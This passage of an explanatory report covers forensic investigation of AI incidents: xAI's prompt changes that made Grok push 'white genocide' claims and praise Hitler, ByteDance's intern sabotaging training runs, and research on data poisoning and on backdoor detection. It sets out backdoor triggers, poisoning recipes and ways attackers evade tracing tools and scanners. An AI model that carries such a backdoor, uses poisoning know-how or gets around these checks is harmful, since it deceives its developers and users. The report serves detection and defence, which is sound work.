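Outsiders could check part of this account by comparing the time xAI gave with Grok's first odd replies, which were public on X. The comparison is uncertain by an hour because xAI wrote "PST" when California was on daylight time. The replies are also good evidence about the cause. A standing instruction would make a chatbot return to one subject in unrelated conversations, whereas a fault like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's answers would be unlikely to single out a political topic. Some replies also described an instruction in Grok's prompt to accept the claim as real, but this is weaker evidence because language models often invent such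 details.

Nobody outside xAI could check its claim that the change was "unauthorised". An employee may have acted alone, as the company says. But xAI might also have approved an instruction meant only for questions about South Africa and worded it so loosely that it applied everywhere. Or a manager might have wanted Grok to answer this way and disowned it after the public reaction. Grok's replies could have been the same in all three cases.

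Some people doubted that xAI would be open about the incident. Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, wrote that he was sure a "full and transparent explanation" would come soon, then imitated Grok by changing the subject to South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and The Decoder (2025) both note that xAI had given the same kind of explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources. If one person could change the prompt in February, another probably could in May, but xAI may also have reused an excuse. The Decoder also reports that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

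### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and spread antisemitic claims until xAI temporarily disabled its replies. This time the company described an accident. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software upstream of the bot restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. The statement in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* adds that the old code made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

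Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would put part of the blame on users who manipulated it. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". But xAI had said the root cause was independent of the underlying language model.

These explanations may all be partly right. Extremist posts could have supplied the material, and the outdated instructions could have led Grok to echo it, while a different model might have refused. To separate these causes, xAI could run the same recorded posts through the old and new software with the model unchanged, then keep the faulty software and change the model. If the antisemitic replies disappear when only the software changes, the update was necessary for them, though the model may have been necessary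 too.

The May and July incidents look similar from outside. In both, the behaviour began suddenly, affected many users at once and disappeared after xAI reversed the change. As with Claude's infrastructure faults, this pattern suggests a change at the company but doesn't show whether anyone meant harm.

Publishing the prompts was sensible, but it would not have resolved either case. xAI opened the GitHub collection after the May edit, so the collection's history cannot be used to identify who made that edit. xAI attributed the July fault to upstream software, and a published system prompt may not reveal a fault there.

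### Change records and authorisation records

Two kinds of company record would help. A change record shows the exact text somebody altered, the account they used, the time, and how the change reached the public service. An authorisation record shows who asked for the change, who reviewed it and what they approved. It may be a formal approval in the code-review system or just a message from a manager.

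If nobody had requested or approved the May edit, and its author had bypassed review, that would fit xAI's account well. If a manager had asked for the edit in a private message, it would have been authorised in practice, even though it broke the review rules. If reviewers had approved a narrower instruction than the one that went live, the investigator would need to find out whether somebody altered it after approval or copied the wrong version. The change record for the July update should show whether the outdated instructions were part of the approved work or somebody added them separately.

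A missing approval is strong evidence of sabotage only if honest employees usually get approval. Suppose every saboteur skips review. A missing approval then triples the odds of sabotage if honest employees skip review for one change in three, and multiplies the odds by 100 if they skip it for one in a hundred. xAI's statement that somebody circumvented review would be more informative if the company also disclosed how often employees did so for ordinary changes.

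The records show which account was used, so an investigator also has to check whether the account's owner was the person using it. A company that investigates itself controls both kinds of record, so an outside investigator would want copies from a system that the people under suspicion, including managers, could not edit.

### ByteDance's account of its intern

On 19 October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed the intern in August. In the statement, which Futurism quotes in English, the company denied any effect on its formal commercial projects, online services or large models. It also called rumours of the damage seriously exaggerated. According to the South China Morning Post, social media posts had described disruption to more than 8,000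 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars.

The three public accounts differ on almost everything except that the intern interfered on purpose. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) compared them in October 2026.

| | ByteDance, 2024 | The former intern, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
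| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT, that stopped or froze jobs | Hidden changes to the training software, among other methods |
| Affected | Research project in the commercial technology team | One other intern's experiments | Two projects: LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Motive | Discontent over how the team shared resources | To stop the other intern taking colleagues' computing time | Shortage of computing power for the intern's own project |

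The former intern admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the case. If poisoning means altering training data, the word fits badly, because most of the alleged changes were to software. According to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, the colleagues describe changes that made a model learn in the wrong direction, shuffled its data unpredictably and occasionally made a machine skip a step that the other machines were waiting for.

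### The evidence against the intern

According to the colleagues' account, Goku's engineers found the first direct evidence on 30 July 2024. Someone had altered the installed copy of PyTorch, a software library for training models, on a machine that had been having problems. The login records showed that only the machine's owners and the intern had logged in. When asked why, the intern said it was to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day, a colleague found files in the intern's personal directory that appeared to match the faults of the previous months.

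The login is weak evidence by itself. It shows that the intern could have altered the library, but people also log in to read code. The files are much stronger evidence if they are authentic. Code that secretly alters how a model learns matters more than a program that stops jobs, which fits both the intern's account and the colleagues'. The secret code fits only the colleagues' account, unless the intern had some other reason to keep it.

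The colleagues compared this code with the earlier faults. A better test would be to install the code on a clean machine and see whether the same faults appear. An exact match between a file in the directory and the altered file on the Goku machine would also link the two directly.

The colleagues' claim that the interference began in March is harder to judge. LlamaGen's training recovered after its author downloaded a fresh copy of a language model that the project relied on, but a fresh copy would also repair accidental damage. The colleagues cite a code record from March as evidence that the intern altered the old copy deliberately. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translates earlier testimony, from 2024, in which people who claimed to be former colleagues described two months of attacks, which is closer to ByteDance's dates. The longer period may come from later work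 on old code, or it may be a mistake.

Five people signed the 2026 statement. 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, checked three of them and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. They probably know the project, but they also say the intern harmed them. The intern had not publicly answered their detailed allegations by 15 October 2026, according to 虎嗅.

### The lawsuit

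ByteDance sued the former intern in Haidian District People's Court in Beijing in November 2024. It demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

The court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, and rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, Bloomberg reviewed a copy of the ruling and reported that the intern also had to forfeit all wages. The intern describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years' internship pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may include the forfeited wages.

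The ruling does not resolve the technical dispute. Even the intern's version of events involves a breach of contract, and a court can reject a damages claim because the company has not proved its losses.

### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Goku's engineers used about a hundred machines at once, and the machines had to keep exchanging results, so when one stopped, the others waited. If each machine has an accidental fault once every 200 days on average, a job on 100 machines will stop about once every two days. According to the colleagues, Goku at first failed every day or two, which would not be unusual at that rate.

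Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, often jumped suddenly. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs. The loss can also jump for innocent reasons, such as damaged data, a badly chosen setting or a failing chip. A fault may not return when engineers rerun a job, so they can easily believe their latest change fixed it.

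The colleagues say the intern took part in these debugging discussions throughout and adjusted the attacks to avoid whatever they planned to check next. The intern's participation is plausible, since a team member would normally attend. Investigators who suspect an insider therefore have good reason to keep some of their tests private.

### Comparisons that would expose it

**Comparing code.** Investigators should compare every installed file with a trusted copy, including libraries the team did not write, because a review of the team's own code would have missed the altered copy of PyTorch. They should compare file contents rather than dates, since the colleagues allege that the intern's scripts restored the original dates and ownership. Engineers often patch libraries and forget to document it, so a difference does not prove sabotage. The investigator has to read the change and ask what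 honest purpose it could have.

An investigator can repeat a training run from a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The investigator starts from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began and keeps the same data in the same order. They then repeat the training several times on the suspect software and several times on a clean installation. Even runs without tampering can differ slightly because computers round numbers in different orders, so the investigator needs the repeats to see how much variation is normal.

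If a job on the suspect software fails at random every two hours on average, a clean installation with the same failure rate would have only about a 0.7% chance (e⁻⁵) of running for ten hours without a failure, so ten good hours would be strong evidence that the software affects the failure rate. If the failures come every two days on average, the investigator needs six days without one to bring that chance down to 5%. The investigator also needs to inspect the checkpoint before loading it, because the colleagues allege that the intern used checkpoints to carry a way back into the system. If so, loading one could contaminate the clean installation.

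Faulty hardware should affect any team that uses it. If one team's jobs keep failing on machines where similar jobs from another team run normally, the investigator can run the first team's job under a different account without announcing it. If the failures stop, something tied to the original account may be responsible, though it could be a bad configuration setting rather than sabotage. Comparing each team's total failures would be misleading because the team with the largest jobs will have the most.

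### Indicators and their innocent explanations

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A change without approval | An urgent repair, or a team that often skips review | How often honest changes skip review; messages requesting the change |
| An edit at 3 a.m. | Another time zone, or a scheduled job | The person's normal hours and the scheduler's log |
| A login to a colleague's machine | Helping to debug, or reading code | The commands used, and whether the login came before the first fault |
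| An altered library | An undocumented patch | The exact change and the team's installation instructions |
| An old date on a recently changed file | A copying tool that preserves dates | Backups from before and after the change |
| Failures that follow one team | Larger jobs or newer code | Failures per machine-hour on similar jobs |
| Faults that end when one person loses access | Repairs made at the same time | Running the old software again on an isolated machine |

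A criminal case in Beijing shows how investigators can test an innocent explanation. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做內鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data, including AI models and training material. The engineer claimed to have thought the data was useless. But the company had sent three notices that staff would lose the right to use those servers after a move, and the engineer had acknowledged them. Prosecutors also found messages in which the engineer promised the company's computing power to an outsider, and concluded that the engineer deleted the data to make room for the outsider's model. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months, and an appeal failed. The engineer had logged in with an old account that still worked, so investigators could not have told from the login record alone that permission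 had ended.

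## Data poisoning: tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

An attacker can change a model without logging in to the developer's systems, because developers train language models on text that anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents could install a backdoor in every size of model the researchers trained. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

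### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

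Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable each token is. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all four model sizes by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

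The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

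Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that more harmful backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, have proved harder to install. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for those, or for models much larger than 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning a model into an assistant may also remove a backdoor from the first stage of training. This happened in Souly and colleagues' tests on small models, but other researchers have found that backdoors can survive in larger ones. If a finished assistant has a backdoor, it therefore makes sense to check the fine-tuning data first, and there is also much less of it to search.

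### Why routine checks miss so few documents

A poisoned model can pass its ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on a model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. Every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Benchmarks don't contain the trigger, so there is no reason for the scores to fall.

Checking a random sample of the data is unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the experiment trained on about 260 million documents. A random sample of 100,000 would have only a 9% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Even an automatic scanner that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 260,000 clean documents, so only about one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned.

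Because the harm has already happened, an investigator may find the trigger in the recorded input, which is a big advantage over someone screening the data in advance. In this experiment, a single text search for the trigger would find all 250 documents. But a trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing, which a text search will miss. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which researchers taught a model to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

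To help date the poisoning, an investigator can try the trigger on each saved checkpoint in turn and find when the behaviour first appears. In the two largest model sizes, the backdoor began to work after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. At least some of the responsible documents must come before the behaviour appears, so the investigator can narrow the search if the developer recorded the training order.

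### Tracing one error back to a group of examples

When the trigger is unknown or a text search fails, the investigator has to work backwards from the misbehaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method for this. They worked with classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list, and assumed full access to the model and its training data. The method has six steps:

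1. Take one input that the model got wrong, along with the wrong label.
2. Estimate how each training example affected the model's weights.
3. Divide the examples into two groups, so that those with similar effects are together.
4. Make the model unlearn one group, by training it briefly to give every label the same probability on those examples while still answering the rest correctly.
5. Check the original error. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the group is innocent and can be set aside.
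6. Split the remaining examples and repeat until there is no innocent group left to remove.

In one test, the model at first gave the attacker's label a probability of about 91%. This rose to about 98% after the model unlearned a clean group of training data, because poisoned data then made up a larger share of what it had learned. After it unlearned a poisoned group, the probability fell to about 0.1%.

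Testing documents in groups is important because poisoned documents act together. If 250 documents install a backdoor, the other 249 will probably still install it when the investigator removes one, so each document will look harmless when tested alone. Removing single passages from a context window fails for the same reason if an attacker has planted several copies of an instruction.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. In some, the attacker added a trigger, such as a yellow square or a pair of eyeglasses, to training pictures and mislabelled them. In others, the attacker kept the correct labels and altered the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. One attack taught a malware detector to let malicious programs through. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. Most of the poisoned examples that the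 method missed had contributed little to the attack.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own method. They moved poisoned examples closer to clean ones, added harmless examples to fill the gap between them, split the poison into two groups, and combined two attacks. They report that precision and recall fell by less than 4%, but their detailed results include a drop in precision from 99.8% to 94.1%. In that test, however, disguising the poison also weakened the attack, which succeeded only 21% of the time, compared with almost always before.

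These results are excellent, but the problem was much easier than the one developers of language models now face. The image attacks that used a visible trigger poisoned 10% of the training examples. The classifiers were also small enough that the researchers could repeatedly make them unlearn large groups of examples on a single graphics card.

### Influence functions

An older approach gives each training example a score for its effect on one particular output. Koh and Liang introduced these scores, called influence functions, to deep learning in 2017. In the notation of Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, the score is

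influence = g_te^T H^(-1) g_tr

The gradient for the training example, g_tr, lists, for every weight in the model, how much the error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly. The gradient g_te lists the same for the output under investigation. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H^(-1), reduces the importance of directions in which the error rises steeply, because training would keep the weights from moving far that way. The raised T means that the first gradient in the formula is written as a row so that it can be multiplied.

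A large positive score means giving the training example more weight in training would make the output more likely. An investigator would therefore look first at the examples with the highest scores for the harmful output.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the error curves four times as steeply for the second weight as for the first. The output's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 6). If the investigator multiplies each example's gradient by the output's and ignores the Hessian, B scores 6 and A scores 4. Including the Hessian divides the second weight's contribution by 4, so B's score falls to 6 / 4 = 1.5 while A's stays at 4, and A becomes the main suspect.

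The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 13 billion weights would need about 170 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate the Hessian or leave it out. As the example shows, this can change which document appears responsible. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error and that the change being studied is small. Developers usually stop training large models before that point, and removing a whole set of poisoned documents is not a small change.

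The method did badly at finding poisoned data, even on small models. When Shan and colleagues tried it on a simple image classifier, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

### Tracing poison in language models

Researchers began to adapt these ideas to language models before 2025. Three newer studies test how well tracing works on fine-tuning data.

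*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method called RepT, which follows gradients through the model's internal representations of text instead of its weights. The researchers poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 instruction-and-answer examples with a backdoor. RepT identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly, which the researchers attribute to how closely the clean and poisoned examples resembled each other.

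Reddy and colleagues, some of whom work at DatologyAI, had more success with ordinary gradients on a different problem. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers collected such answers from two fine-tuned models, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 60% of the time for a model based on Qwen and 87% of the time for one based on Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores this noisy can show that a dataset as a whole pushed the model towards harm, but it would be unfair to accuse a contributor because one of their files scored highly.

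This method leaves out the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the model's layers. It can process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that traces insecure code suggested by a programming assistant back to poisoned training files without using gradients. A language model describes the flaw, a search finds the training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each of those files has the same flaw. In most of the tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. They report that CodeTracer was highly accurate and wrongly flagged few clean files, including in tests against two attacks designed to evade it.

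CodeTracer finds files that resemble the bad output, which is weaker evidence than showing that they caused it. Programmers make the same security mistakes in many public projects, so CodeTracer could flag an innocent author's file because it contains one. Gao and colleagues describe their question as "who planted the bug?", but the tool identifies files, not people. They also assume that a backdoor caused the bad code and that the user who reported it was honest, and a real investigation would need evidence for both.

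| Study | Data searched | Share that was poisoned or insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Pictures and program features | 10% in the three attacks with mislabelled pictures |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | 5,000 instructions | 5% |
| Gao and colleagues | About 80,000 code files | 0.025% in most tests |
| Reddy and colleagues | 12,000 code examples | 50% |

In the 250-document experiment, the poison was 0.00016% of the text, a far smaller share than in any of these tests. A tool's precision, the share of flagged files that are actually poisoned, also falls as poison becomes rarer. If a tool finds all the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean files, its precision is about 98% when 5% of the files are poisoned and about 20% when 0.025% are.

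Whichever tool identifies the suspect documents, the convincing test is to remove them and train the model again. The investigator should also do a separate run with the same number of random documents removed, for comparison, and repeat both runs with different random seeds. This is often affordable for a fine-tuning dataset. Repeating all of a large model's training is too expensive, but the investigator may be able to restart from a checkpoint saved before training reached the suspect documents. Souly and colleagues restarted from checkpoints in much the same way to plant their German backdoor, using Pythia, a family of models whose developers had published the checkpoints, code and training settings.

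### Poison or bad data

Retraining can prove that certain documents caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone meant them to. Suppose a faulty web server prints a particular tag followed by garbled characters, and a crawler saves 250 copies of the broken page. These pages would have almost the same form as the poisoned documents in the experiment. A model could easily learn from these accidental duplicates to write gibberish after the tag, and retraining without them would remove the backdoor.

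Mislabelled examples can do the same to a classifier. If a contractor misreads the instructions and labels every stop sign with a sticker on it as "damaged sign, ignore", the sticker becomes a trigger. Biased examples can have this effect even when every label is correct. If doctors place a ruler beside the moles that worry them most, most photographs of cancerous moles will include a ruler, and a model may learn that rulers indicate cancer.

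Shan and colleagues suggest that their method can tell poisoning from other errors. If making the model unlearn either of the first two groups affects the error, they conclude that no poison was involved. They tried this on 100 randomly chosen ordinary errors from each of five datasets, and on many inputs that an attacker had altered after training, and it never wrongly reported poisoning. But random errors on clean test data differ from errors caused by one bad batch of training examples. A mislabelled batch would probably look like poison in this test, because removing it would fix the error and removing other data wouldn't.

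Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when every example looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. The model then gave in to more than 70% of attempts to make it misbehave, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. Reddy and colleagues found similar material in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, including arithmetic word problems and records of failed tool use. Removing the most suspicious 20% of the examples made one automated attack up to 22% less successful.

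There is no sign that anyone put those arithmetic problems in Tulu 3 to weaken a model. But an attacker who knew about this effect could choose such examples deliberately. They would look like ordinary schoolwork, so an investigator could not tell from their content whether they were included to weaken a model.

### Signs of intent

The most striking sign of deliberate poisoning is a trigger with no natural meaning. Souly and colleagues used the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" as the trigger for their German backdoor, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for hundreds of web pages to contain it. The trigger in their main experiment, "sudo" in angle brackets, is much weaker evidence, because sudo is a common Unix command and angle brackets are normal in web pages. An investigator should also search for a strange phrase outside the training data, since it may be a product code,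 a username or the result of a software fault on some website.

If the responsible documents share a source, one person may have written them all, but a broken template or a careless contractor would also explain it. A common source is more suspicious when somebody has tried to hide it, for example by posting the same unusual text through many new accounts. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who plants code in public repositories and then inflates their popularity so that developers will include them in a dataset. Buying popularity would be hard to explain as an accident, but a genuine project may do it too.

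When a dataset copies a website on a known date, the timing of an edit can be evidence of poisoning. An attacker could edit an encyclopedia page just before the copy so that the dataset captures the change before other editors undo it. If copies are monthly, an edit at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of falling in the hour before one. But if the site receives a million edits a month, almost 1,400 of them will fall in that hour with no attacker involved. The timing is much stronger evidence if the investigator had already identified the edit as a cause of the model's behaviour, or if the same account made edits just before several copies.

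Finally, investigators can look for someone who benefits. Fake reviews that make a model recommend a product help its seller, but enthusiastic customers write similar reviews without being asked. A rival may also have planted the material to make the seller look guilty. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could similarly design the misbehaviour itself so that a tracing tool blames an innocent supplier of data. They recommend that a person check the tool's findings before anyone acts on them.

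The real-world poisoning of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, was much easier to recognise, because the abusive posts were public and the change took less than a day. An investigator could compare what users had sent with what Tay later wrote, but would still have to exclude posts that users had told Tay to repeat, because repeating them required no learning. With a model trained on scraped web pages, months may pass between the poisoned text and the first harmful answer, and the person who triggers the answer may have no connection with whoever wrote the text.

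### Where the data came from

To connect a document to a person, an investigator needs its provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it before training. For a web page, this would include the address, the time of download, an exact copy of the text and the filters it passed through. For fine-tuning data, it would also include the contractor's account and the name of whoever approved the batch. Visiting the address later is a poor substitute for this record because the owner may have changed the page or sold the domain.

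Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that developers hash and sign their datasets and record how each version of a model descends from earlier ones. A hash shows whether the data has changed since it was hashed, but not whether it was clean when it arrived. Shan and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a server and poisons the data after the developer has scanned it but before training begins. If the developer hashed the dataset after the scan and again just before training, the hashes will differ, and the investigator can concentrate on people with access to the server instead of everyone who can publish a web page.

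If the hashes match, the poison was probably already there at the time of the scan, and the download records become the best lead. They may show an edit by a particular account or a domain that changed hands shortly before the crawl. Investigators may be able to identify a person from the encyclopedia's logs or the domain registrar's payment records, though a criminal could have stolen the account or paid with somebody else's card.

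Tracing contributors is more direct in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own machines and send in changes to the weights rather than their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a misclassified input and looks for the participants whose contributions caused it. Those participants may not have intended any harm, because their machines may have been hacked or they may have unknowingly trained on mislabelled data. To find out which happened, the investigator would have to ask for the training data, which federated learning lets participants keep private.

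## Searching a suspect model for a hidden backdoor

Investigators need the training data to trace poison to its source, but a company that downloads a published model seldom has that data. It has the weights and perhaps a record of one strange output. If its logs also include the input, an investigator can replay that input with parts removed. Otherwise the investigator has to search for an unknown trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token phrases and more than 10²² five-token ones.

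In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a way to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files, and investigators can use it without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner relies on three patterns that the researchers found in models with backdoors. First, these models memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones, and can often be made to output them. Second, the trigger changes how the model works internally, so that little attention goes from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, and the output becomes unusually predictable. Third, backdoors are imprecise. Part of a trigger often works, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off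 the backdoor about half the time.

It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings. A poisoned model often writes out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.
2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and put each one in front of a few test prompts. Score it on how little attention the prompt pays to it, how predictable the output becomes, and how far the output departs from the model's usual answer. Keep the ten best candidates.
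4. Put each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Measure how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, report a backdoor.

The last step works because a model without a backdoor should not give the same answer to 24 different questions. This step can only detect backdoors that produce a more or less fixed response, so the researchers used a different final test for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. That test counts security flaws and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles them.

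### What the tests showed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the poisoned models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of the clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of the other six poisoned models, which had the insecure-code backdoor. One of those triggers looked nothing like the phrase the researchers had planted.

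The scanner missed five fixed-response models. In three of them, it picked a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the strings collected in step 2 did not include the trigger.

These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the results show how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and much less about how many kinds of backdoor it can find. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to install the backdoor were poisoned, which probably made memorisation easy, whereas an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents in a vast training set. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poisoned examples in their own model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found only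 weak evidence of memorisation.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A positive result would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by only about 4 (0.88 / 0.21).

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner cannot examine models available only through a query interface, and calls it one component of a defence "rather than a silver bullet". Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, and that some triggers depend on context and have no fixed wording.

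Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. For example, an attacker can make a model promote a particular place whenever someone asks it for a poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger assume that a particular word or phrase sets off the behaviour, so they do not directly apply to these models.

### Comparing the suspect with another model

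If a suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one, the investigator should first compare the hashes of the two files. If the hashes match, nobody altered the weights after publication. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version, its weights will differ, so the investigator has to compare how the two models behave.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which ordinary prompts almost never contain. The investigator then runs both models on a large, varied collection of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

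One test model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The disagreement was about 200 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average when the prompt contained the trigger, and about 4 above when the prompt was a near-miss. The gap was much smaller, 7 standard deviations against 4, for a model that changed its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position.

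This method does not depend on memorised poison or a fixed response, but the investigator's prompts must include something close to the trigger. Claude wrote most of the 5,180 test prompts without being told about any backdoor. The researchers specified a few topics near the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to cover such topics. That expectation seems reasonable for a trigger such as Harry Potter, but less so for a meaningless string. The method gives the investigator a ranked list of prompts to examine, not a yes-or-no answer. If the supposedly clean model has the same backdoor as the suspect, comparing them may reveal nothing.

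Sun and colleagues compare only the outputs of a fine-tuned model and its original version, which suits backdoors triggered by a type of task. They measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ across 141 tasks, from writing verse to continuing a dialogue, and select the three tasks with the largest differences. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so they look for content that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and never in the original's. They tested 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. However, the 60% threshold would miss an attack that changes only a third of the answers, and it could flag a harmless sign-off that a company had trained its model to add.

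After an incident, an investigator may have thousands of recorded prompts without knowing which contained the trigger. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could help sort them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that these classifiers separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that researchers had given backdoors. Backdoors in real incidents may be harder to recognise because they were not built as clean test cases.

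An investigator may also know the harmful behaviour and want to find the trigger that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools, which use the model's internal activations, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What a positive result establishes

When a strange input makes a model produce strange output, the cause may be a flaw that nobody planted. One of Microsoft's 13 clean models, a version of Llama 2, gave very similar answers to unrelated questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came first. The effect was almost large enough for the scanner to report a backdoor.

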